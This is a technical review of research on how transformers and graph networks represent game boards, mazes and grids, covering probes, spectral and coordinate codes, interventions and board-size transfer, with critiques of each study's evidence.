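| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Boards from real games, encoded with a random vector for each square and colour | 24% |
| Boards with random contents | 3% |

The middle row shows that game statistics alone produce some of the pattern. The rest appears to come from Othello-GPT, but the similarities are not a direct measurement of the network. For any invertible matrix A:

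```
( A r(s) )ᵀ ( A⁻ᵀ B ) f(c) = r(s)ᵀ B f(c)
```

Stretching or skewing the square vectors and adjusting M to compensate can therefore change their similarities without changing the predictions. The pattern of similarities depends partly on which of these equivalent solutions the probe's training reaches. The baselines are a useful comparison because their probes have the same design.

The pattern also isn't clear evidence for a coordinate code. Similarity is highest for nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal, and these are the lines along which Othello discs change colour. In a plain coordinate code, two squares a knight's move apart should be more alike than two squares three steps apart on a row. A relational code based on lines could reverse that order. The 54% figure can't distinguish the two codes, because any rule that depends only on row and column gaps would score well.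 Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board in tensor-product form.

### The same game with scrambled move names

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested how much of the code depends on the names and rules of the game. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants, either one at a time or in equal mixtures of two. The Iago variant keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

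For a network trained only on Iago, the scrambling makes no real difference, because the original names were arbitrary too. The mixed network is more informative because one set of weights has to handle both games. Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes for each game on this network and compared the vectors for the same square and content. The average cosine similarity was 0.03, no better than chance. For each layer, they then found the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that best maps one game's vectors onto the other's. Applying it raised the similarity to 0.98.

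Random vectors reach 0.68 under the same procedure, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up 192 vectors. That is still far below 0.98. A rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so the close match means that the angles between vectors are nearly the same in each game. These angles may still not form a map, because a rotation could match the squares in any order if the vectors for different squares were all at right angles. A useful extra control would keep each square's three vectors together but match them to those of a different square.

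An intervention provides stronger evidence that the two codes work alike. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to activations from matching games, pooled across all layers. They then ran the network on classic games, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored the output as predictions for Iago, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The score was −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 with it at any of the first seven layers. In the last layer, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on, because no later layers remained to continue the computation in the new directions.

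The network therefore processes the two games in much the same way, up to a rotation. It may keep two copies of the code in different directions, or it may reuse one set of directions and assign them to different squares. Either way, renaming the moves would affect a coordinate code and a relational one in the same way. The result therefore shows that the code doesn't depend on the names, but not whether it is coordinate or relational. Chawla and colleagues also trained each network only once.

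Two variants keep the names but change the rules. In NoMidFlip, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own. Vectors for NoMidFlip and the classic game had a similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers, even without rotation. For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67 without rotation and more than 0.90 in most layers with it. Editing one game's board with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using its own probe.

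In the network trained on classic Othello and NoMidFlip, the code differed most between the games at squares where the two sets of rules often led to different contents. In the last layer, how often the contents differed explained 95% of the variation between squares. The code for a square therefore depends on both its location and what tends to happen there.

### Comparing seven language models

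Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes don't show how a network arranges information as a whole. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

To compare what the models had learned, they used a method developed for matching word vectors across languages, which learns a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. The supervised version learns the map from pairs of vectors for the same position. The unsupervised version has no pairs and instead trains the map to make the first model's vectors indistinguishable from the second's. The similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the models, the data and the version.

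Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models recover the layout of the board up to *isomorphism*, meaning that the squares may be renamed as long as the relations between them are preserved. No model could do better from random games alone, because reflecting the board across a long diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. The games therefore contain no information about which version is the original.

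The similarity scores don't establish even this much, because they compare the models with each other and not with a board. Two models that both used a relational code would match well, and vectors that mainly tracked the number of moves played might match too. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their first choices were still illegal in the random games. High similarity between models that make so many illegal moves suggests that some of the similarity comes from something simpler than the board.

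Yuan and Søgaard also offer more direct evidence. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right board positions without training on paired examples. This is a stronger claim than similarity between models, and the similarity scores can't support it. In some of their examples, the move vector closest to that of the predicted move belongs to an adjacent square. This fits both a map-like code and a relational one in which neighbours are closely linked.

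### Local rules without a unified board

Othello-GPT cannot work out the board in the obvious way, by replaying a whole game and updating the board after each move. At each token, a layer can use only what lower layers computed at that token and earlier ones, so each update that depends on the previous one needs another layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full replay would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and the network has eight.

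The network may instead combine many local rules, each of which is usually right. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises and extends a 2024 analysis that found a typical rule in a single unit of the second layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is sometimes wrong, because a move at A4 doesn't always capture discs on that line, so other rules have to correct the mistakes.

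Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit in the feed-forward layers, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. They limited each tree to four successive tests. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 units. Some of these units are active when a particular move becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

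They then switched off the units associated with one pattern of discs. If the trees were right, this should make a move less likely in positions where that pattern made it legal (the targets), but not in positions where a different pattern did (the controls). For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of target positions and 0.76% of control positions. The average drop in probability was only twice as large in the targets, 0.062 compared with 0.031. The units therefore contribute to the predictions, but the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

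These rules apply to specific squares, as one would expect from a design that doesn't share weights between squares. A convolutional network would apply one capturing rule across the board. The transformer's rules for different squares could still be shifted copies of one another, which would be a rough, learned form of weight sharing. The decision trees describe each unit separately, so they don't show whether this is so.

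A network can use local rules and still encode the board. Singh and colleagues think the earlier layers build up the contents of the squares, and the sixth and seventh layers use them to find legal moves. The board directions could then serve as a common format in which many local rules pass on their results, without the network ever using the board as a whole.

Late in the game, the order of the computation supports a more piecemeal account. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer in which all 64 squares were correct and the first in which all the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use simpler rules. Editing a disc in the second half of the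 game left only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit, which shows that the network still uses the board.

The encoded board is also less complete than the average accuracy suggests. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent.

### Chess from move text

Researchers have trained similar models on chess. According to *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), Toshniwal and colleagues introduced the approach by training transformers to predict chess moves, then testing whether the predicted moves were legal and what probes could read about the board. Karvonen later studied how such models encode the board and the players' skill.

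The notation affects what such a model needs to learn. Walker and Lyons write each move as a piece's starting square followed by its landing square, such as d3c4. A network can then update most of the board by moving whatever is on the first square to the second, which would work even if the squares had arbitrary names. Only castling, promotion and en passant captures need extra rules. Predicting legal moves still requires knowing how pieces move and what blocks them. But an accurate chessboard recovered from this notation is weaker evidence of spatial structure than an accurate Othello board, because each Othello move also changes squares that the move doesn't name.

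Their benchmark uses 10 million human games. After each move, a network has to give the full state of the game, which consists of the contents of all 64 squares and 11 other values, such as castling rights and move counts. Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks are trained to output the correct board, with a separate classifier for each square. Their success therefore can't show that they arrange the squares in a plane, for the same reason that success with 64 separate probes can't.

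Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs that update a hidden state after each move. The recurrent networks did much better at about 3 million and 8 million parameters, where all the networks had only one or two layers. This fits the limit on replaying a game, but with six layers and about 40 million parameters, all four designs got the complete state right in at least 99.95% of positions from human games.

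On random legal games of the same lengths, these larger networks were between 96.60% and 99.03% accurate. On random games at their full length, the best network in the study reached only about 80%. The rules of chess are the same in all three tests, so the networks must have learned updates that work better in familiar positions. A collection of local rules would produce this kind of error, but so could a single, imperfectly learned update rule.

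## Transformers that read mazes and grids as connections or walks

A coordinate code is easier to tell from a relational one in a maze than on an open board such as Othello's, because a maze has walls. Researchers can also write a maze as a list of connections, with no geometry in the input. If transformers that read tokens tend towards relational codes, the ones that read mazes are the place to look for them.

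### Mazes written as lists of connections

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small GPT-style transformers on such lists. Each input gives the maze's connections in random order, then the start and the target, and the network learns to write the shortest path cell by cell. Every cell has its own token, and before training the vectors for neighbouring cells are no more alike than those for any other cells. The larger of the two main models, with 9.6 million parameters, wrote exactly the right path for 82% of unseen 6-by-6 mazes without loops.

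They found that cells that are close on the grid have similar trained token vectors in the smaller model, at least over short distances. These vectors are the same for every maze, so they can't encode the walls of a particular maze. The similarity probably comes from the training data as a whole. Each connection joins two neighbouring cells, so over many mazes a cell's token appears in connections with all its neighbours, and together the connections make up the open grid.

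They also studied adjacency by training a separate linear probe for each of the four sides of each cell, using only the vector at the marker that opens the path. By the second layer of the larger model, these probes could reconstruct whole mazes. Like the 64 Othello classifiers, these separate probes show that the vector encodes the walls, but they don't show that it represents the maze as a plane.

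In the smaller model, a head in a late layer attends mostly to cells one open step from the current cell. It also gives some weight to cells a larger odd number of steps away. Adjacent cells separated by a wall are an odd number of steps apart, so the head seems to attend partly to neighbours behind walls.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found where the network assembles the connections. Their two six-layer models solved about 95% of mazes. In the input, a semicolon closes each connection:

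```
A  link  B  ;     B  link  C  ;     C  link  F  ;
```

At each semicolon, some first-layer heads attend to the token either one or three places back, where the two cells of that connection are listed. In one of the models, the heads divide the grid like a chessboard, with one head attending mainly to "white" cells and two others mainly to "black" cells. Every connection joins a white cell to a black one, so together the heads attend to both cells, whichever is listed first.

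To see what the heads write, Spies and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The two models encode a token's place in the sequence differently. The model with rotary position encodings had a single feature for each connection, while the one with learned position vectors used two, a general feature for semicolons and one for the particular connection. The researchers suspect that the second model doesn't fully separate the maze from token positions, which might explain why earlier attempts to edit such models along a probe's direction failed.

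Switching a connection's feature on or off changed the path the network wrote, though switching features on worked better. The models could handle more connections than they had seen in training when the researchers added the extra ones as features, but failed when a longer input list supplied the same connections. The limit therefore lies in how the models process the list, not in how they encode connections.

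A code with one feature per connection may still carry information about position, even though it is about as relational as a code can be. The heads build each connection's vector from the vectors of its two cells, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues had found that such cell vectors can reflect the grid.

### How connections alone can give coordinates

A short calculation shows how closely the two codes can coincide. Take the open 3-by-3 grid and give each cell i a number v(i). The *graph Laplacian* L replaces each number with the sum of its differences from the neighbours' numbers:

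```
(Lv)(i) = Σ ( v(i) - v(j) )      (sum over the neighbours j of i)
```

An *eigenvector* of L is a set of numbers that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue means that the numbers change little from one cell to its neighbours. The smallest is 0, for numbers that are equal everywhere. The next is 1, and it has two independent eigenvectors:

```
x:   1  0 -1        y:   1  1  1
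     1  0 -1             0  0  0
     1  0 -1            -1 -1 -1
```

For x, the sum at the corner A is (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) = 1, which is A's value. At B it is (0 − 1) + (0 + 1) + (0 − 0) = 0, which is B's value, and the other cells work the same way. Plotting each cell at its two values draws the grid exactly, using only the twelve edges and no directions or coordinates. Any rotation of the drawing is an equally good solution, so the edges don't determine which way is up.

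On larger grids, the match is close but not exact. With four columns, the values along a row are 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 (up to an overall scale), so the middle gap is about 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. A linear regression from these values to the true column numbers would still have an R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Now put a wall between D and E by removing one edge. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.67, and its eigenvector, scaled to the same length as before, becomes:

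```
x:   0.93  -0.15  -0.78
     1.40  -0.51  -0.89
     0.93  -0.15  -0.78
```

The y eigenvector stays the same because D and E both have the value 0 in it. In the new drawing, D and E are 1.91 apart instead of 1, and E and F are only 0.38 apart. In a coordinate code, D is still at (1, 2) and E at (2, 2), so the network has to record the wall separately. If the wall fills E, the remaining eight cells lie evenly around a circle. A and C are then 1.41 times the radius apart, and D and F are twice the radius apart, although both pairs are two cells apart in the plane.

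A probe that recovers coordinates from an open grid therefore can't show that a network uses a coordinate code, because it could also recover them from a code built entirely from connections.

### Spectral codes in arbitrary graphs

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) reported a *spectral* code, meaning one made from Laplacian eigenvectors, in transformers that find shortest paths in connected graphs of up to ten nodes. These graphs needn't fit on any grid, so there are usually no true coordinates to learn. The researchers renamed the nodes and shuffled the edges at random for every sample. Two-layer networks gave the right path about 99% of the time, but one-layer networks could not learn the task.

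As in the maze lists, a separator token follows each edge. In the second layer, some heads attend to the separators of edges that touch the current node, and others to those of edges that touch the target. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared the distances between the separators' vectors with the distances in a spectral code for edges, in which two edges count as neighbours if they share a node. They averaged the network's distances over 100 relabelled copies of each graph, because a separator's vector can't reflect edges that come later in the list. In a network with four heads, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.92.

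They then wrote a path-finding procedure that uses only the spectral code. From the current node, it repeatedly takes the edge that lies nearest to any edge at the target. The procedure found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases. A single eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, and they used more for the others. They appear to have added eigenvectors until the path was correct, which requires knowing the answer, so the 99.32% figure probably overstates how well the procedure works.

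The spectral account also predicts that a network needs at least as many dimensions as a graph can have edges, which is 45 for ten nodes. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. This fits the prediction, but it equally fits a code with a separate direction for each edge, like the one in the maze transformers. The correlation is also ambiguous, because any code that places nearby edges close together would correlate with the spectral one. There is good evidence that distances between the vectors follow the connections, but weaker evidence that the network computes anything like eigenvectors.

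### Grids that appear in the middle of a prompt

A language model can learn the layout of a grid from its prompt without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk between neighbouring words, and gave the resulting list of words to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The list did not include the direction of each step. They averaged each word's activations over the most recent part of the walk and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. When the walk was long enough, the plot for a late layer looked like the grid.

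To measure the change, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of connected words:

```
E = Σ | h(i) - h(j) |²      (sum over connected pairs i, j)
```

The energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. Park and colleagues also proved that if a set of vectors minimises this energy without collapsing, its two main directions are exactly the Laplacian eigenvectors used above. A relational code would therefore produce the grid in the plot, so the grid is no evidence of coordinates. The plotted grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, and they attributed this to the walk visiting the central words more often. The four-column eigenvectors have the same uneven spacing even though every cell is counted equally, so visiting frequency may not fully explain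 it.

They suggest that the model carries out something like a search for the lowest energy. A simpler process could have much the same effect. Suppose each word's vector moves a tenth of the way along each of its differences from its neighbours:

```
h(i)  ←  h(i) - 0.1 · Σ ( h(i) - h(j) )
```

Each such step multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − 0.1λ. On the 3-by-3 grid, ten steps leave 35% of the x and y patterns, 11% of the pattern with eigenvalue 2, and about 0.01% of the pattern with eigenvalue 6. Averaging alone would thus turn random vectors into a drawing of the grid. Attention that mixes each word's vector with the previous word's would have roughly this effect, since the previous word on a walk is always a neighbour.

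The new layout doesn't erase what the model learned in training. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model came to follow the scrambled order well. In a preliminary test, changing the activations along the main directions affected the model's predictions, so these directions are probably not just a by-product.

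*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeats the walking task and finds that the layout generally sharpens as the context grows, although it later degrades for some combinations of model and graph. The researchers then asked models to use the layout, either immediately after the walk or after intervening text, and the models struggled. A clear grid in the activations is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with it.

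In these experiments, the prompt supplies the graph, whereas *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) studies associations that training stores in the weights, as it does the token vectors in the maze transformers. A network can store these associations as a lookup table or as a geometry in which related items lie close together. Both fit the training data equally well, but networks tend to learn the geometry. It still appeared when the researchers removed the pressures from the training signal, architecture and optimiser that are usually thought to rule out a lookup table. Some of the spatial order in token-based networks may therefore have a cause that nobody has yet identified.

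### Walks with compass directions

The input changes considerably when it includes directions. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained a network with the GPT-2 design on random walks over a 4-by-4 grid. Each walk alternates between cell names and moves:

```
aq EAST px SOUTH rm WEST kd NORTH ...
```

The names are random pairs of letters that change with every walk, so the weights can't store which name belongs where. But adding up the moves gives the position relative to the start. In the example, east and west cancel, as do south and north, so the walk is back where it began and the next name must be "aq". To place the walk on the grid, the network also has to infer where the edges are, which a long enough walk reveals.

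A linear probe for the cell's true coordinates had an R² of 0.15 in the first layer and about 0.93 in the eighth, where the typical error was about 0.3 of a cell. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. Baumgartner and colleagues describe this as a Cartesian coordinate system. On an open grid, though, a spectral code could also give perpendicular directions and an even higher R², so the probe alone can't distinguish the two.

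They also intervened on the network by copying the first layer's attention output at a direction token from one walk into another. In 97.4% of trials, the network then predicted the cell that lay in the copied direction from the second walk's position. The output thus acts as a general instruction to move one cell, which is what a network that adds up steps would need.

In a second experiment, they set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer, then asked the network to name the cell that completes a loop. For loops of four to twelve steps, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% when they did it at the eighth layer or later. By then, the remaining tokens hold everything the network needs from the earlier moves. The near-zero scores may partly reflect damage from zeroing so many vectors, but that can't explain the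 perfect scores. When the path went one step out and back, accuracy reached 100% by the second layer, because first-layer heads can look up the cell before the current one.

In the last two layers, the coordinates disappear and cells cluster by the moves available from them. Each corner has its own cluster, edge cells group with others that allow the same three moves, and the four central cells form a single cluster. Predicting a legal move requires only knowing which moves are available, so the network loses distinctions between positions once its output no longer depends on them.

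Its accuracy also depends on the length of the walk. It was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% after about 11 and rose above 96% beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip as a switch from simply reversing the last move to using a map. Some of the dip must come from the input itself, because reversing the last move is always legal, but after a short walk no network could infer how far the grid extends in the other directions.

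### Averaging moves into a position

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives the most complete account of how a transformer sums steps. Its walkers take 20 steps on an unbounded grid and must finish at a fixed point. The input lists only their moves, not the cells they visit. The best possible prediction of the next move depends on the walker's position and the number of steps taken, not the route. For example, suppose a walker that must return to its start has gone right, right and up. With 17 steps left, the chances of the next move are 31% for left, 28% for down, 22% for up and 19% for right.

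The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers. The attention head in the first layer averages the moves so far, giving each nearly equal weight. The vectors it writes for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite moves cancel. After t steps that lead to position (x, y), the result contains x/t, y/t and a signal that grows roughly with log t. In the example, x/t is 2/3 and y/t is 1/3. Together, x/t, y/t and the log t signal account for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at this stage.

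Much of this comes with the architecture. If a head averaged four unrelated vectors, one for each move, a linear probe could still recover x/t and y/t, because the average contains the share of each move. The average would also contain the balance between horizontal and vertical moves, which is irrelevant to the prediction. Training removes this extra information by making opposite moves cancel. So the network learns the grid-like plane, though attention makes it easy to learn.

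One version of the task tests the network on a grid with obstacles, which Baumgartner and colleagues' open grids lack. Obstacles block several cells, including (1, 0), so a walker at (0, 0) needs four steps to reach (2, 0) instead of two. A spectral code would place these two cells farther apart. After the first attention step, the plain coordinates still explained the activations well, as expected if the network adds up moves without regard to obstacles. The later feed-forward step reshaped the code to suit each version of the task. In one-layer networks, a measure of similarity between the codes for the open and obstacle versions fell from 0.82 to 0.43 across that step.

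The coordinates also contain more information than predicting the next move requires. Because of the obstacles, a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only move up or down, with equal probability, yet the activations differ between the three positions. Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well, and probes could recover the same coordinates from their hidden states, but the coordinates accounted for only part of the variation in those states.

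### Maze tests of large language models

Recent tests of commercial language models also compare input formats, but most measure only the models' answers. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models from 2025 the same kind of maze either as a list of connections or as a text grid with a symbol for each cell. The table shows how often the models found the right path across 50 mazes of each size when told to reason step by step.

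| Model | 5-by-5, list | 5-by-5, grid | 9-by-9, list | 9-by-9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the four models did far better with the lists, and Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that they lack a robust spatial model of the maze. This conclusion calls for caution because a path counted as correct only if it matched the reference solution exactly, although many of the mazes contain loops and may have other shortest paths. On 7-by-7 text grids, Gemini and GPT-5-mini both scored between 14% and 16% with each of three prompt styles, which suggests a common limit in the test. The sample grid printed in the paper has no solution because walls block both cells next to the exit, though it may be only a careless illustration.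 Newer models have since replaced these four, and the study did not examine activations.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed the activations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model text grids with one token per cell and took activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. Their probes predicted a cell's contents from these activations and the cell's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer was right for up to 75.7% of cells, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

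Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison can't show this, because of how the linear probe works. With h for the activations and c for a possible content, its score for the cell at (x, y) is:

```
score(c) = w(c)·h + a(c)·x + b(c)·y + k(c)
```

The difference in score between any two cells doesn't depend on h, so the probe ranks the cells in the same order for every grid. It could not find the agent even if h held the agent's exact coordinates along two directions. A probe with a hidden layer can compare the queried cell with the encoded position. The result shows that rough positions are present in h, but it doesn't show their format.

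After the model wrote out its reasoning, the better probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. Replacing activations changed the model's behaviour only when Arghal and colleagues replaced them in all layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Each cell has its own token, so the model may keep an image-like layout across those tokens, where these probes were not applied.

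### One architecture, different training

Baumgartner and colleagues also trained a second network with the same GPT-2 design on a different task using the same grid. It had to read a walk that visits all 16 cells once and then write the shortest path between two of them. It solved this task perfectly but did not develop the same map. Cells that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal midline had nearly identical positions in the main directions of its activations, though the network must still distinguish them somehow to find the paths. On 5-by-5 grids, it found only 3.6% of paths that run straight from one edge to the opposite one.

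They then trained this network further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of complete tours. It became more flexible, with over 97% accuracy on the new walks, and its early layers showed a rough grid that never became clean. The network kept using the list of moves throughout. When they zeroed the earlier direction tokens, accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, with no jump at the eighth.

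The difference may come from which tokens the networks were trained to predict, rather than from goal-seeking itself. The random-walk network learned from its predictions at every token. The shortest-path networks learned only from the path they wrote, so their training did not directly reward keeping track of position while reading the walk. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained their larger maze model only on the path, and it still encoded the whole maze by the second layer. However, it encoded the maze as connections, which were listed explicitly in its input. Training on the answer alone seems to be enough for a network to collect facts given explicitly in the input, but perhaps not enough for it to turn a series of moves into coordinates.

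Token-based transformers therefore have no single way of encoding mazes and grids. When the input lists connections, their activations follow those connections, even if a plot of the activations looks like a map. They learn to add moves into coordinates when the input is compass moves and they must make a prediction at every step. It is least clear how they encode a walk without directions, because Park and colleagues used only open layouts. A simple test would be to remove one link from their word grid. The words on either side should move apart if the layout comes from connections, and stay where they are if the model has inferred a plane.

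## Graph networks on grids and boards

A graph network can link only the squares that its input connects, unlike a transformer with one token per square, which can link any two. The geometry a graph network receives therefore depends on which squares the edges join.

### The message-passing update

With h(v) for the vector of node v, one step of message passing is:

```
M(v)  =  AGG m( h(v), h(u) )       (over the neighbours u of v)
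h(v)  ←  U( h(v), M(v) )
```

The functions m and U are small learned networks shared by all nodes. AGG combines the messages without regard to their order, for example by taking their sum, mean, minimum or maximum. If the edges have features, m takes those as input too.

When each node stands for a square, h(v) can hold information about that square, as the square's token does in the chess transformers. The layout is then image-like, but the formulas don't involve a plane, and renaming the nodes makes no difference as long as the edges change to match.

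### Nine cells with unlabelled edges

Take the open 3-by-3 grid with its twelve edges. Give every cell the value 1, and let each step add the neighbours' values to the cell's own:

```
start        step 1       step 2
1 1 1        3 4 3        11 15 11
1 1 1        4 5 4        15 21 15
1 1 1        3 4 3        11 15 11
```

The values distinguish corners, edge cells and the centre, but further steps can't distinguish cells of the same kind. Every corner has two edge cells as neighbours, every edge cell has two corners and the centre, and the centre has four edge cells. Cells of the same kind therefore receive the same messages at every step, whatever m and U are. With the mean or maximum instead of the sum, all nine values would stay identical.

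*Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that a graph network that sums neighbours' features can distinguish as much as any network of this type. It can distinguish no more than the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, an older procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. On an empty 8-by-8 board, such a network can distinguish at most ten kinds of square, because every other square is a rotation or reflection of one of those ten.

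Pieces and other markers break the symmetry. With the agent at D, the 3-by-3 grid has six kinds of cell, and the network still can't tell A from G. Adding a target at C lets it distinguish all nine cells by their relations to the agent and the target. It still can't tell up from down, because reflecting the whole position gives the same vectors at the reflected cells. This doesn't matter in Othello or Go, where a move is a choice of node, but a Sokoban agent has to choose between moves called "up" and "down".

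### Direction labels and convolution

Labelled edges can supply the missing directions. Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Grid-to-Graph*, used a type of graph network that has a separate weight matrix W(r) for each label r:

```
x'(a) = g( W(0)·x(a)  +  Σ  1/c(a,r) · Σ W(r)·x(b) )
```

The outer sum runs over the labels, and the inner one over the neighbours b that have label r. The constant c(a,r) is the number of those neighbours. On a grid with eight labels, one for each direction including the diagonals, a cell has at most one neighbour per label, so c is 1 and each inner sum has a single term. This leaves one matrix for the cell itself and eight for its neighbours, which is a 3-by-3 convolution. A missing neighbour at the border contributes nothing, as with zero padding.

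The border now reveals position, as it did in the convolutional networks. Start every cell at 1 again, and let a neighbour on the left add 1, one on the right 2, one above 4 and one below 8, without counting the cell itself:

```
10  11   9
14  15  13
 6   7   5
```

One step gives each of the nine cells a different value. The network never receives the cells' coordinates, but Jiang and colleagues compute the labels from them, so the geometric information comes from the labels.

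On a grid with unlabelled edges between horizontal and vertical neighbours, a graph network that sums the vectors of each square's neighbours is a convolution whose kernel has the same weights in all four directions and zeros in the corners. A graph's main advantage is therefore that its edges can connect squares that aren't neighbours on the grid.

### Which relations help an agent

Jiang and colleagues tested three groups of relations. Local relations are the eight labels described earlier. Remote relations link a cell to every cell on its left, on its right, above it or below it, at any distance. The third group links cells in the same row or column, and adjacent cells regardless of direction.

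On five small Atari-style games, removing the local relations hurt performance on almost all of them. The other two groups of relations together improved performance on three games and did not hurt it on the other two. A network with only local relations performs the same computation as a stack of convolutions, yet it beat the convolutional baseline on two games and lost on one. This is likely because, after these layers, the graph network takes the maximum of each feature over the board, while the baseline passes the whole grid to a fully connected layer. A difference in scores between a graph network and a convolutional one may therefore have little to do with how either encodes the board.

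They also trained agents to cross two rivers of lava, then tested them with three. In another test, the agents could cross only through a pair of portals. Without retraining the agents, they rewired the graph so that the edges leading into one portal came out at the other. The table gives average returns. The logic network learns soft logical rules over the same relations.

| Network | Two rivers (training) | Three rivers | Portals |
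|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.958 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
| Logic | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| Graph | 0.958 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

The portal test resembles an intervention on a relational code, because it changes which places are connected without moving them. The convolutional agent had no information about the portals, so it could only enter one by chance. Jiang and colleagues count the graph agent's result as successful generalisation, but 0.096 is a small improvement on 0.040. Without further training, the graph agent could handle more lava but made little use of the portals.

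### Players that move to larger boards

A graph network can run on any number of nodes, so several groups have trained game-playing programs on small boards and tested them on large ones. AlphaZero combines a convolutional network with a search through possible moves. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv replaced the convolutional network with a three-layer graph network. Its edges are unlabelled and join squares only to their horizontal and vertical neighbours. An extra node connected to every square carries information across the board, but it sends the same vector to every square.

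The graph network trained for about three days on Othello boards up to 8 by 8, and on Gomoku and Go boards up to 9 by 9. Its opponents were convolutional versions of AlphaZero that trained on the large test boards for about ten days in Go and roughly 25 to 30 days in the other games.

| Game and test board | Graph player's average score (win = 1, draw = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Othello, 16 by 16 | 0.54 |
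| Othello, 20 by 20 | 0.84 |
| Gomoku, 17 by 17 | 1.00 |
| Gomoku, 19 by 19 | 1.00 |
| Go, 15 by 15 | about 0.78 |

The opponents were weaker than the name AlphaZero suggests, because limited computing power forced the researchers to use a shallow network. In 19-by-19 Gomoku, even a version of the graph player whose network evaluated only parts of the board scored 0.98. The clearest evidence of transfer comes from games against a simple rule-based player on a 16-by-16 Othello board. The graph player trained on small boards scored 0.85, while the same design scored 0.32 after three days of training on the large board. In all these games the search applied the rules exactly, so a good score doesn't require the network to encode where captures happen.

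In their only analysis of the network's internals, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv built Othello positions on boards from 6 by 6 to 350 by 350 and compared the vectors for two moves, a good one in the top-left corner and a bad one in the bottom-right. The two groups of vectors were almost entirely separate along their main directions of variation. This shows that the network distinguishes a corner move that captures discs from one that doesn't, but not that the vectors encode location, because without discs on the board the two corners would be identical to this network.

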